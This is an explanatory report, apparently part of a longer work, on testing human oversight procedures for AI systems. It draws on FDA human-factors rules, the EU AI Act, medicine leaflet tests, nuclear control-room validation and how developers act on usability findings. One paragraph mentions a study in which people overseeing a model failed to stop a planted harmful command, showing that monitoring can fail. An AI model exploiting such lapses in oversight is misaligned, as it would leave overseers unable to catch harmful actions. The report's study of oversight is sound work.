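### Twelve graders and their paper screens

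Observers can also let people oversee a system and then ask what they need. Faas and colleagues did this with 12 people in four groups of three. Two groups were computer science students and two were psychology researchers, nearly all of them doctoral students. All had graded student work before, but not with AI. After overseeing an AI grader, they discussed their experience, and in a second session each group designed a screen on paper.

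Participants tried to check every answer partly out of habit. One explained that the answers looked so much like an ordinary exam that they fell back on their old way of grading. In response, two groups removed the choice to accept or reject each grade and left a single button for finishing the whole task, because they expected a button beside every answer to make people feel obliged to judge each one. Claude Code's permission prompts do require people to answer each one, and many seem to cope by answering without reading them.

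Besides a clear role, the participants wanted insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues and with the AI. Their screens grouped unusual or borderline answers, showed how certain the AI was, and reminded people to take breaks. One group added a "Board of Shame", where graders could share the strangest student answers.

They also disagreed about what they were supposed to catch. One participant looked for points that the AI had awarded wrongly, and felt bad about lowering students' marks. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI might wrongly fail, and enjoyed the work more. Although they had the same instructions, the first would mostly have lowered marks and the second would mostly have raised them. A procedure for overseeing an AI grader should therefore specify which errors matter most. This one did not, and a formative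 test with three people would have been enough to discover the omission.

The workshops collected experiences and ideas but did not count the errors people caught, so they cannot show that the new screens would improve oversight. Some of the participants' wishes could make it worse. One group gave the AI a human name and face, and another wanted a penguin that dances when a student has written a good answer. These features might make the work more pleasant but the overseer less critical. Another participant wanted to start with the grades the AI was least certain about, which makes sense unless the AI is certain about its worst errors. The participants also came from the researchers' own universities and had overseen the system for only 20 minutes, and someone who has done it for six months may want different things.

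### Combining logs with interviews

In surveys of daily use, as in questionnaires after a usability test, people cannot report errors they did not notice. They may also overrate themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% said they fully understood what the agent was doing, whereas almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. The survey respondents and interviewees were different people, but an interviewer can also ask follow-up questions, which is not possible with a form that offers "full understanding" as an answer.

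Paid surveys can also attract unreliable responses. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They discarded 251 because the respondents had finished implausibly fast, and another five because the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model.

*Radiology AI Lab* says that questionnaires also miss how a radiologist and an AI tool interact from moment to moment, and its researchers built a simulated reading room to measure this as it happens. Logs from real use record some of this interaction at less cost, but not the reasons behind it. If dismissed sepsis alerts on one ward double within a month, the test team can find the ward and the week in the log, but only the nurses can explain the increase. They might say that a new manager has complained about unnecessary examinations, or that the alerts have become worse. The team can then recreate the situation the nurses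 describe and see whether a changed procedure helps.

### Unpublished tests

A hospital choosing an AI tool would want to know whether the developer had tested the tool's guidance with the people who would oversee it. If the public documents mention no test, the developer may never have run one, or it may have run one and shown the results only to a regulator or kept them private.

Other information about AI devices has the same gap. Mirugwe cites a review covering about a decade, in which developers disclosed the demographic make-up of the training data for fewer than 30% of authorised devices. Some of the other developers must have known at least part of this information without disclosing it. Counting the usability tests in public summaries would likewise miss any that developers ran but did not report. The count could also make developers' testing look better than it was, if a summary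 called a session with five employees a usability test.

Mirugwe also writes that clinicians are routinely absent when companies develop AI diagnostic tools. If so, many developers have probably not tested their guidance properly with users, but the claim comes from an opinion piece, not a count of tests. A regulator that holds the developers' files could count the tests by comparing what developers submitted with what they published. A hospital can ask a developer for its test report, which any developer that has run a validation test will have. If the developer cannot produce one, the hospital has good reason to run its own test before nurses rely on the page.

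## What regulators require and how they treat test findings

Regulators can demand a test, whereas a hospital can only ask the developer for a test report. Regulators differ widely in how far they use this power. The FDA reviews many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them in the United States. The EU AI Act sets duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. EU medicines law makes drug companies consult patients about the leaflet in the box. The NRC uses a manual called NUREG-0711 to review the design of new control rooms at US nuclear plants. Of these rules, only the AI Act is specific to AI. The FDA's rules cover AI that is part of a medical device, while the rules on leaflets and control rooms apply to AI oversight only by analogy.

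| | US medical devices | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU medicine leaflets | US nuclear control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a test with users required? | The FDA recommends one if use errors could cause serious harm | Not expressly | Companies must consult target patients, usually through a test | NRC reviewers expect one |
| Who may take part? | At least 15 people per user group, with rare exceptions no employees of the maker | No rule | People who might have to rely on the leaflet | Plant operators, but nobody from the design organisation |
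| Who runs it? | The maker or a firm it hires | The developer, if it runs one | The drug company or a firm it hires | The applicant |
| Who judges it? | The FDA, if the maker submits the results | For most listed uses, the developer | The medicines authority | The NRC |
| What follows a failure? | A fix and new test data, or a case for accepting the residual risk | The developer must correct a system that breaks the rules, but no rule covers a failed user test | A revised leaflet and another test | The applicant resolves failed criteria before the NRC accepts the design |

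### The force of an FDA recommendation

The FDA's human-factors guidance uses "should" to mean that something is recommended but not required, so a manufacturer may choose another approach that satisfies the law. The law is less specific than the guidance. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a July town hall meeting, describes the main duties. Manufacturers of certain devices must validate their designs, and ISO 13485, an international standard that the FDA has written into its regulation, requires them to set usability requirements early. They follow their own procedures to decide when a validation test with users is necessary.

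Rules for a single type of device can go further. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Gastroenterology-Urology Devices; Classification of the Gastrointestinal Lesion Software Detection System* (2023) sets legally binding special controls for software that marks possible lesions, such as polyps, on the video during an endoscopy. These controls include a usability assessment showing that the intended users can use the software safely and correctly. The doctor who performs the endoscopy also oversees the software, so the order requires an AI system to be checked with the people who oversee it, although it sets no number of participants.

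Elsewhere, the main reason to follow the recommendation is that the FDA can keep a product off the market. A developer of a sepsis system could in theory skip the test with 15 nurses and 15 clinical leads, but it would have to convince the FDA's reviewers in some other way that they can use the system safely. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, writes from experience that reviewers expect to see test results. She advises companies to have the results ready even if they believe they don't have to submit them.

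The FDA will not check whether anyone has tried the instructions given to benefit officers or to engineers who supervise software agents, because their systems are not medical devices.

### Answers the FDA does not accept

Suppose again that four of 15 nurses dismiss the repeat alert in the validation test, and the developer wants to launch next month. The FDA does not accept putting the instruction in bold type as a fix unless the developer provides new test data showing that the changed text reduces the risk to an acceptable level. The same applies to a promise of additional training. If a design change could reduce a harmful error, the developer also cannot launch the current version and promise to make the change in the next one.

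The strictness of these rules is justified because a rewritten instruction relies on a new prediction about how nurses will behave, and the developer's last prediction was wrong. The new instruction may also cause an error that nobody made before. For example, if it tells nurses in bold type to see every patient again after every repeat alert, they may have no time left for the patients who triggered no alert.

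The new test only has to cover the tasks that the change affects. The developer can send the FDA a draft test plan before the first session. This is worth doing for an AI system because settling in advance which faulty outputs the nurses should see is much easier than arguing about it afterwards.

The developer's remaining option is to trace the error to its cause in the design and argue that reducing the residual risk further is impossible or impractical and that the benefits outweigh it. "Impractical" is open to dispute, since a developer may use it for a change that is only expensive. A nurse who has just made the error may know of a simple remedy. According to the FDA, participants often suggest design changes in the interview after the test. A developer that had not considered these suggestions would have a weak case.

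When a manufacturer changes a product because people made errors with it in actual use, the FDA also recommends that the test team explain the known problem to participants, show them the old and new versions, and ask whether the new one is better and whether it could cause other difficulties. The team should do this after participants have finished the ordinary tasks, because a nurse who has just heard that others overlooked a repeat alert will look out for it.

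All of this comes from the 2016 edition of the guidance, which the FDA replaced in August 2026. The consultancy Research Collective reports that the FDA lists three changes: updated definitions, a revised section on documentation, and the removal of an appendix with a sample report. None of them alters the rules on participants, failed tasks, residual risk or modified devices.

The FDA's new definition of "abnormal use" could still matter for oversight. The FDA treats abnormal use separately from use error, and manufacturers have to design for it only up to a point. According to Research Collective, the 2016 definition focused on reckless or deliberate misuse, including sabotage, while the new one covers a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control any further through the user interface.

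The second half of the definition makes it difficult for a developer to classify an overseer's habit of approving everything without reading it as abnormal use. The safety operator in Tempe deliberately watched a television show, but Uber later installed a camera system that sounded a chime when a driver looked away. A reasonable means of control was therefore available, so under the FDA's definition the developer of a similar medical device could not dismiss her behaviour as abnormal use. The definition does not apply to cars, but developers of other AI systems could sensibly adopt it.

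### Three levels of paperwork

The FDA can judge only what it receives. In 2016 it drafted a list of device types for which it most wanted human-factors data. The Federal Register (2026) records that a draft based on risk replaced the list in December 2022. The FDA issued the final version on 29 May 2026 and has applied it since 1 August. As officials explained at the FDA town hall, there are three categories:

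- **Category 1:** The manufacturer submits a conclusion and a short summary. This is for a modified device whose interface, users, uses, environment, training and labelling all stay the same.
- **Category 2:** The manufacturer submits a detailed rationale for leaving out validation test data. In the FDA's example, an implanted infusion pump gets a larger reservoir. The labelling and software change to reflect the new volume, but the physician programs the pump as before.
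- **Category 3:** The manufacturer submits a full report with a validation test. This would apply if the same pump exchanged its monochrome screen for a touchscreen with new menus, because the change affects critical tasks on a complex device with a history of use errors.

Under the 2022 draft, a new device with critical tasks went straight into Category 3. Lenz explains that the final version adds a decision point where the manufacturer considers the interface's history and complexity and whether the existing safeguards are adequate. A new blood lancet, for example, involves critical tasks, but it is simple and closely resembles lancets already on sale, so a rationale is enough.

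A new sepsis system that lets a clinical lead switch off the alerts for a whole hospital would probably belong in Category 3. *Decision Point D and Other Changes That Will Affect Your Next FDA* lists factors that favour validation testing, including novel technology, complex interfaces and known use errors in similar devices. A developer could still argue that hospitals have used sepsis alerts for years, but that would be a poor argument if staff had mainly dismissed them. At the town hall, Anthony Maiorana of the FDA declined to define a complex interface, partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what "complex" means.

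The categories determine what a manufacturer submits, not how it tests. Andrea Fiala of the FDA confirmed this when asked whether a Category 1 device had to meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers keep their human-factors records whether or not they submit them. But if nobody outside the company reads a test report, the company is the only judge of its own results. Lenz thinks the FDA may start to look at these records more closely during inspections. That would partly solve the problem, though usually after the product is in use.

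### A better algorithm with different mistakes

In one of the FDA's Category 1 examples, a manufacturer improves its software's algorithm for detecting lesions but leaves the interface unchanged. The FDA asks only for a statement that the change does not affect human factors and a short summary of the earlier evaluation, and its sample text is two paragraphs long.

This is less obviously right from the doctor's side. The screen looks the same, but part of her job is to find the lesions the software misses, and an improved algorithm may miss different ones. Suppose a group of patients has 1,000 polyps, 200 of them flat and hard to see. The old version misses 50 flat polyps and 50 raised ones. On her own, the doctor finds 30% of the flat polyps and 80% of the raised ones. The new version misses only 70 polyps, but all of them are flat.

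| | Flat polyps missed by the software | Raised polyps missed by the software | Polyps missed by software and doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 | 50 | 35 + 10 = 45 |
| New version | 70 | 0 | 49 + 0 = 49 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the software misses 30% fewer polyps, but patients are slightly worse off because the doctor is bad at finding the ones it still misses. This is the result if the doctor searches as carefully as before. She may search less carefully once the software has become more reliable, which would make the result worse. Many real improvements will help everyone.

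The FDA's example is defensible if the new version makes the same kinds of mistake less often. The agency would also normally look at data on the algorithm's performance. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA warns that good overall performance can hide poor performance in a subgroup, and asks for subgroups to be analysed separately. An analysis by type of polyp would reveal the problem in the table. But the performance reviewer has to realise that the algorithm's performance also matters for human factors, and a two-paragraph statement that nothing has changed for the user does not prompt that.

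The test for Category 1 also means that a manufacturer that told overseers less about its system's mistakes has less to submit, because a change in labelling moves a product out of the category. If the manufacturer told doctors in the old instructions for use that the software often misses flat polyps, a new version with a different weakness would need new instructions, and the manufacturer would have to go on to the questions about critical tasks. If the old instructions never mentioned the weakness, they don't have to change.

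The FDA partly addresses this in its older guidance, which recommends that manufacturers also analyse a change's indirect effects on use. A different pattern of errors is one such effect. Before declaring that nothing has changed, a developer should run both versions on the same recordings and sort the errors by type. If the types and their proportions are similar, a summary is enough. Otherwise, a few doctors should try the new version on cases that contain its typical errors.

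### Risks below serious harm

Many misunderstandings of an AI system are too minor for the FDA's validation test, which is for critical tasks. For example, a nurse may order unnecessary blood tests after reading a risk score of 40 as a 40% chance of sepsis, when it is only a position on a scale. The validation test could leave out this error because it causes no serious harm, even though thousands of patients might have blood drawn needlessly.

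Appendix D of the January 2025 draft addresses this gap. The FDA wrote it to help developers decide when a usability test could support their control of risks, and how to design and describe one. It covers tests done in addition to human-factors validation and tests done where validation is not required. Usability here includes whether users consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret and apply information about the system. The FDA says a process similar to the one for critical tasks can also show that a developer has other risks under control.

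This comes close to what an oversight procedure needs. An overseer has to understand what a score means, what the system cannot detect and when to doubt it, which are mostly matters of interpretation. The draft also separates performance validation from human-factors validation and usability evaluation, which developers easily confuse. Performance validation examines whether the model meets its specifications, for example by measuring how many cases of sepsis it detects. Human-factors validation and usability evaluation examine whether people can use the device safely in context. A model that passes performance validation may still fail these if nurses misread its scores.

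The draft also asks developers to report any differences between the model version they tested and the one they release, and to assess how those differences affect safety. The FDA wants this partly to prevent anyone from adjusting a model to fit the test data. This requirement would be just as useful for tests with overseers. If 15 nurses worked with one version in March and hospitals receive another in June, the report should list the differences, and the developer should explain why the nurses' results still apply.

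The appendix is only a recommendation, and it is part of a draft that the FDA has marked as not for implementation. The FDA put the final version on the B-list, for lower-priority guidance, of its fiscal 2026 agenda. The final guidance on human-factors submissions was on the same list and appeared in May, so being listed there does not mean a draft has been abandoned. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, still planned to finalise the AI guidance.

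### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers' instructions

The four most relevant articles of the EU AI Act apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide on welfare benefits or select job applicants.

Article 9 requires the developer to manage risks throughout the system's life. The developer must reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, then through other safeguards, and must also provide information and, where appropriate, training. It must consider the knowledge and experience it can expect the deployer to have. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The developer must test the system before putting it on the market, using measures and thresholds it defined beforehand.

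Article 13 requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and that deployers can understand. They must also describe the human oversight measures and the circumstances in which the system may create risks. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias.

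Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers and monitor the system in use. Deployers with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities.

None of these articles expressly requires a test with overseers, but the Act arguably implies one. Article 9 requires tests to ensure that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including that people can oversee it effectively. Without watching some benefit officers try, it is hard to know whether they can recognise a wrong refusal and take over the claim. The same is true of whether deployers can understand the instructions.

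The opposing argument is that lawmakers wrote about testing the system and could easily have added the overseers. Walter publicly asked for such a test while the Act was still a proposal, so the idea was available. Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled, appropriately and proportionately, to do certain things, which a developer may read as a duty to supply the tools. On that reading, a stop button and a page of instructions would be enough, even if few people could use them under pressure.

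The first reading fits the purpose of the Act better, because a button that nobody can find does not make oversight effective. But a developer that adopts the second reading may not have to defend it before launch. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including welfare and recruitment, the developer assesses its own compliance with no outside check beforehand. National authorities can examine the documents later. Biometric identification systems may need an outside assessment, as may AI in products that already require one under EU product-safety law.

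Article 26 can worsen the effects of an untested procedure because it requires a benefit office to follow the developer's instructions even if nobody has tried them in a benefit office. After a month, the office may find that officers cannot review disputed claims in the prescribed order because the files arrive in a different order. The office can report the problem and ask for new instructions, but testing should have found the problem before the office used the procedure with real claimants.

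The EU postponed these duties when it amended the Act in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. Developers therefore have more than a year before the first date, which is enough time for several rounds of testing their procedures with overseers.

Much will depend on the harmonised standards, which set out the technical detail of the Act's general requirements. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. This delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties. The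 standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, was still a draft when the EU decided on the new dates.

The people who write that standard have considerable influence over whether developers test with overseers. Standards are voluntary, but most companies would rather follow one than argue with an authority about what "effectively" means. If the standard required a usability test of critical oversight tasks, such tests would probably become routine. Most developers would supply only a list of controls if that were all it required.

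### A pass mark for leaflets

EU law is more explicit about the leaflets that come with medicines. Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines, requires each leaflet to reflect consultations with the patients it is for, to ensure that it is legible, clear and easy to use. The company must give the results to the authority that decides whether it may sell the medicine. The Directive does not specify a method, but companies usually run the kind of user test described earlier.

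The European Commission's 2009 readability guideline suggests trying a medicine's package leaflet on a few people first and then on two groups of ten. For each question, 90% of participants should be able to find the information, and 90% of those who find it should be able to show that they understand it. Companies therefore have to reach 81%, or about 16 of 20 people, on each question. If they fall short, they revise the leaflet and test it again.

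A fixed pass mark like this is useful because everyone knows it beforehand. The FDA has no equivalent for medical devices, so the manufacturer and the agency must discuss each serious error. But the pass mark for leaflets is too low for an overseer's critical tasks. If 16 of 20 clinical leads suspended the alerts on the right ward, the other four would have left a faulty system running or switched off a working one.

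Twenty people are also too few to show reliably whether a leaflet meets even this mark. If only 70% of all readers could find and understand a fact, there would be a 24% chance that at least 16 of the 20 in the test managed it. A company that keeps testing small variations of a poor leaflet will probably eventually pass by luck. A regulator that set a pass mark for oversight procedures would therefore have to see every test the developer ran, including those that failed.

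If a new leaflet closely resembles one that has already passed, the company can refer to the earlier test and explain why the results carry over, instead of testing from scratch. Allowing the same for oversight procedures would be a sensible way to save money on testing. For example, if the developer of the sepsis system also sells a kidney failure alert with the same screens and suspension steps, one test of the suspension procedure could cover both products. The developer would still need a separate test of whether nurses notice wrong kidney scores, because the signs of a wrong score are different.

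### Operators in a simulated control room

In nuclear power, the equivalent of a usability test covers far more than a text. NUREG-0711 (third revision, 2012), a manual for the NRC's own reviewers, covers the whole human side of a new control room, from task analysis to procedures and training. Like the FDA's guidance, it is not binding on companies, but an applicant that ignores it has to satisfy the reviewers in another way. Near the end of the process, crews of operators validate the design by handling simulated events with the final screens and procedures. This review takes place while the design can still change, unlike the NRC's inspections after Three Mile Island, which examined plants that were already running.

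Under the rules, participants should be people like those who will work in the plant, such as licensed operators, and not engineers or training staff. The applicant should also exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in its earlier tests, and crews chosen because they are known to be good. A developer testing the sepsis page could easily break the last two rules without noticing. It may reuse the nurses who helped with the drafts because they are friendly and easy to reach, and a hospital asked for volunteers will tend to send its best people.

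NUREG-0711 also warns applicants against biasing their choice of events by relying too much on ones that are easy to stage, familiar and well structured, or certain to end well. Boeing's simulator tests are an example of what this rule is meant to prevent, because they moved the stabiliser without the alarms that a faulty sensor would have set off. For an AI system, the easy event is an output so absurd that anyone would reject it. A better test includes plausible errors, and some errors whose first sign is that nothing happens.

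Before the test, the applicant decides which measurements determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the result. If a crew fails one of the pass/fail measurements, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the NRC accepts the design. After the plant opens, the operator should keep monitoring how well people perform, so that later changes to the control room or training do not gradually make the test results invalid. This monitoring is more important for AI systems than for reactors because AI systems change more often.

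An applicant can afford a full-scale simulator because a reactor costs billions and the plant needs the simulator for training anyway. Few buyers of a benefit system could justify that expense. But a company with remote assistants for driverless cars already has a control room, screens and recorded video from its fleet, so it could run this kind of test at a modest cost.

### AI laboratories' own frameworks

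Laboratories that build the most capable AI models have written their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they need. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group reviews the evidence that safeguards work, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The framework asks for evidence about safeguards in general but does not prescribe usability tests with the people who monitor the models. In September 2026, OpenAI also published a text on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case that relies on people to notice and stop harmful actions needs a measurement of how often they do so, because assumptions about this can be very wrong, as Anthropic's study with the planted command shows.

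### What a rule's existence shows

Companies in the EU have tested leaflets for two decades, and medical device makers routinely run validation tests with 15 people per group. This is good evidence that testing written guidance with its users is practical. It is weaker evidence that the tests are affordable, because companies that could not afford them may have dropped products, and nobody counts those products. The evidence also comes from products that change more slowly than many AI systems.

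The fact that regulators require or expect a test does not show that it prevents harm. Regulators often introduce rules after an accident, under pressure to act, and rarely set up a comparison group. A rule may then last because it works or because nobody wants to be responsible for abolishing it. The randomised experiment with the injectable medicines guide is better evidence about the effects of testing than any of these rules, although it left the effect on serious errors uncertain.

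The FDA's new categories might allow a better comparison. Some devices with critical tasks will now reach the market based on a written rationale, while fairly similar ones will have a validation test that the FDA has reviewed. A researcher could compare how often hospitals report use errors with each group. The simplest devices will tend to have the rationale, so comparing all devices would make testing look less effective than it is. A fairer comparison would include only borderline cases, such as devices for which the manufacturer proposed a rationale and some reviewers asked for a test while others did not.

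## Weighing test findings against developer judgement

Outside medicine, few developers of AI systems have to show anyone their test results before launch. A developer that disagrees with a finding can ignore it, and sometimes that would be right. The test team has watched 15 nurses for two hours each, whereas the engineers know how the system works and may have followed hundreds of people using it.

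Suppose the sepsis page now includes a step to leave the alert open after seeing the patient, until the next blood results arrive. In the validation test, four of 15 nurses close the alert as soon as they leave the bedside. In the interview, they explain that an open alert looks like unfinished work. The test team recommends deleting the step. The engineers refuse because the system treats the patient's readings when the alert is closed as normal for him. If a nurse closes it while he is still ill, he has to become much worse before the system alerts again.

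### What each side knows

The engineers and nurses disagree about one step, but they are answering different questions. Watching nurses shows whether they will leave the alert open, and four of them closed it, however clear the engineers may think the instruction is. The engineers know how closing an alert early affects later alerts. Nurses cannot see this effect, so a nurse who says early closing makes no difference is guessing, even if all her colleagues agree.

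Whoever is accountable for any harm should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer is accountable for selling the system and the hospital for using it on its patients, so either should be able to reject the risk. Engineers and testers can advise them, but test results and wiring diagrams do not determine whether the risk is acceptable.

In this example, the test team is right that nurses will close alerts they have dealt with, and the engineers are right that closing them early is dangerous. The developer could therefore label the button "Seen, waiting for blood results" and have the system close the alert when the results arrive. The test team alone would have removed the step. All 15 nurses would then have passed a second test, because they would have been closing alerts as the page instructed, but patients would have got later warnings. The engineers alone would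 have kept the step, and many nurses would have kept ignoring it.

Engineers can also be wrong about their own system. At Three Mile Island, the procedure for a stuck relief valve left out the fact that the reactor would keep losing coolant. The hospital should therefore ask for evidence that early closing matters. The developer can run old patient records through the system twice, once closing the alerts early and once closing them late, and compare when the next alert appears. If the difference is only a few minutes, the step is not worth the confusion.

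Developers may also have good evidence about behaviour. Frøkjær and Hornbæk (2004), in *Input from usability evaluation in the form of problems and redesigns*, interviewed developers at Jobindex, one of Denmark's largest job sites. One dismissed a reported problem because practical experience showed that users could manage the task, probably meaning the site's logs. Logs of thousands of visitors can be better evidence than a small test. A developer can also fairly object that a scenario could never occur, for example if the test team's mock-up let nurses close an alert that the real software would have kept open.

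### What developers do with findings

Research on how developers respond to usability findings comes from ordinary software, with no AI and no overseers. It shows how developers behave when a mistake wastes users' time, and they may behave differently when a mistake could kill a patient.

The developers at Jobindex felt they already knew most of the problems. They considered some minor and had not had time for the rest. They used the reports mainly to decide what to work on first. The developer of the sepsis system might likewise have known for months that some nurses close alerts early. In that case, the useful part of the finding is how many nurses did it.

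In *Comparing usability problems and redesign proposals as input to practical systems development* (Frøkjær and Hornbæk, 2005), 43 students looked for usability problems in a website through user tests or inspection, and most also drew up redesigns. The developers rated the redesign proposals as more useful than the problem descriptions, though none wanted only one of the two. The proposals gave them new ideas for problems they had long struggled with. However, they rejected some proposals as too complicated, and one developer complained that a proposal ignored the consequences for the rest of the system.

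The format of usability feedback may matter less once developers start working with it. In *Exploring the value of usability feedback formats*, three developers initially preferred redesign proposals, multimedia reports and annotated screenshots to plain lists of problems. After they had used the feedback for some time, their ratings no longer differed significantly, although three people are too few to show that the formats are equally good.

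Professional evaluators often give poor advice on how to fix a problem. In *Making Usability Recommendations Useful and Usable*, Molich, Jeffries and Dumas (2007) rated 84 comments from the 17 teams that had examined a New York hotel's website. The comments concerned six problems that at least ten teams had reported. Only 14 comments contained a recommendation that was both likely to solve the problem and clear enough for a developer to carry out. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not test the proposed changes or consult the site's developers.

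Some of the advice was clear but wrong. One team recommended deleting the site's "Run_of_House" room type because participants did not understand it. The term means the hotel chooses the room at check-in, which may matter to its business. Another team wanted to remove the credit card logos because people tried to click on them, but the logos showed guests which cards the hotel accepted. Deleting the confusing sepsis step would be the same kind of mistake. Test teams should still propose redesigns, but someone who knows why the feature exists has to check them.

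### Which problems get fixed

The developer effect is developers' bias towards fixing problems with particular characteristics. In *A Multi-Perspective Approach to Tracking the Effectiveness of User Tests*, Law looked for this effect among the developers of a website for exchanging teaching materials. Nineteen people from four European countries tried the site and ran into 81 problems, of which the developers fixed 31 (38%) in the next version.

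The developers fixed 47% of the severe problems and 26% of the minor ones. They fixed 47% of the problems that affected more than a fifth of users and 37% of those that affected only one person. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this small study does not establish that severity or frequency predicts whether a problem gets fixed. Effort may have mattered more, because the chief developer rated none of the fixes as taking "very long".

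Vilbergsdóttir, Hvannberg and Law (2014), in *Assessing the Reliability, Validity and Acceptance of a Classification Scheme*, followed two development teams, one working on a university's learning platform and the other on a system for recording hydrological data. Both teams said that frequency and severity influenced their priorities most, but deadlines and budgets limited what they could fix. The first team had to finish before the semester began. The second was maintaining other people's code and worried that any change might have unforeseen effects elsewhere.

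The hydrology team also attributed about a third of the problems to users' lack of knowledge or training. The team could address some of these with a short presentation because the users were nearby. The developer of a sepsis system cannot brief every agency nurse on every night shift, so "they need more training" is a much weaker response to problems with that system.

*Problem Prioritization in Usability Evaluation* (2006) reports that the influence of evaluations depended heavily on doing them early, even in a project that welcomed feedback. The main cost was fixing problems, not finding them. This is a problem for validation tests, which come last, when changes are most expensive and the launch date is close. A developer that has already run formative tests should have fewer arguments at that stage about what to fix.

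Who reports a problem may also affect whether developers act on it. Uldall-Espersen (2008), in *On the understanding of industrial usability work in IT-systems development*, cites a comparison by Følstad, who found that developers were much more likely to act on problems reported by experts in the users' field than on those reported by usability experts. An experienced nurse might therefore be the best person to present the results of the sepsis test. But developers' greater willingness to act on field experts' reports doesn't necessarily mean those reports are more accurate.

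Some projects fix far more than Law's 38%. Molich and colleagues describe a study of ten inspections at Digital Equipment Corporation in which developers committed to fixing 78% of the problems. Every problem came with at least one recommendation, which may have helped, but the 78% includes fixes that were promised and not necessarily made. Uldall-Espersen worked on an administrative system at a Danish bank, where 30 of 40 proposed redesigns went into use. He was also the system's developer, so he did not have to persuade a sceptical engineer. The four redesigns that seemed most important drew on several evaluations and on people with different kinds of expertise.

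Even a developer that accepts a finding may not solve the problem. Law invited three of the original participants back to try the new version of the teaching website. Fifteen of the 31 fixes helped at least mildly and five made things worse. Nine of the fixes were for problems that had not affected any of the three people in either version; without those, 15 of 22 fixes helped. The worst fix was for an error message that people overlooked. The developers enlarged the text but kept the colour. This took very little time, and the system's manager said it was a typical approach.

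The fixes may not account for all 15 successes. Of the 50 problems that the developers had left unfixed, 19 no longer troubled the three participants either. The participants may have got used to the site or stopped complaining about it.

### How much the developer's estimate is worth

Before the sepsis test, the developer expected 2% of nurses to close the alert early. In the test, 27% did. Anyone combining the two figures has to decide how much evidence the developer's estimate represents.

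In *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, Groth, Smith and colleagues use an existing method to estimate how likely nuclear plant operators are to make errors, then update that estimate with simulator results. Their work doesn't involve AI, but the same arithmetic applies to nurses who oversee AI systems.

The method describes the earlier belief about the error rate with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. It amounts to having seen α failures in α + β earlier uses. If x of n people then fail in a test, the new estimate is:

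(α + x) / (α + β + n)

If the developer's estimate is given the weight of 100 observed uses, it corresponds to two failures and 98 successes, or Beta(2, 98). If it is given the weight of only ten, it corresponds to Beta(0.2, 9.8). The table shows how each distribution changes after four failures among 15 nurses.

| What the 2% might rest on | Worth in observed uses | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
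| A figure that three engineers agreed on in a meeting | 10 | (0.2 + 4) / (10 + 15) | 16.8% |
| An estimate with no stated weight | 25 | (0.5 + 4) / (25 + 15) | 11.3% |
| Records of 100 nurses following the same step | 100 | (2 + 4) / (100 + 15) | 5.2% |
| Records of 1,000 such nurses | 1,000 | (20 + 4) / (1,000 + 15) | 2.4% |

The second row treats the estimate as half a failure, which is the default Groth and colleagues use when they have only a single figure. At a rate of 2%, half a failure corresponds to 25 uses.

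The developer and the test team can agree on what happened in the test and still end up with estimates of 5.2% and 16.8%. They disagree about what experience the developer's judgement rests on, which they can investigate. If the developer has records of 100 different nurses who followed this step on real wards, 100 is a fair weight. If ten nurses followed it ten times each, the records deserve less weight. Records of an older version, or of the developer's own staff, deserve even less. If the developer's figure came from a meeting, even a weight of ten may be too high.

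The more experience a developer claims, the more a poor test result needs explaining. If the developer's estimate were worth 100 uses, four or more failures among 15 nurses should happen only about once in 1,000 tests. If it were worth ten uses, they should happen about once in 70. Such a surprising result suggests that the earlier experience came from different nurses or conditions, or that something went wrong in the test. The formula does not check for either problem, so someone has to check for both separately.

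Sometimes the weight given to the developer's judgement makes no difference to the decision. Suppose the hospital accepts an error rate of at most 3%. The developer would need about 355 earlier uses, with a failure rate of 2%, to keep the new estimate that low. If it has far fewer, the hospital would reach the same decision whether it counted the developer's judgement as ten uses or 100.

The calculation also treats all nurses as alike. If four of the five agency nurses in the test closed the alert early and none of the ten permanent nurses did, an average of 5.2% or 16.8% would describe neither group. *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data* (2021) presents a more elaborate method that allows for such differences between crews of operators.

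The FDA would not base a decision on these percentages, because it considers the probability of a use error very hard to determine. The Bayesian estimate is more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for deciding whether the system is safe enough to launch.

### Who gets the last word

If the developer and the test team still disagree, the simplest rule is to let the developer reject any finding as long as it gives its reasons in writing. This is quick and prevents technically wrong changes to the procedure, but weak reasons are easy to write, especially just before a launch. Hospitals should therefore be able to read the reasons and check that they address the finding. For example, the developer has a good reason to keep a step if closing the alert early resets the baseline, but if it rejects a finding because "the instruction is clear", it needs observations of nurses to support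 that claim.

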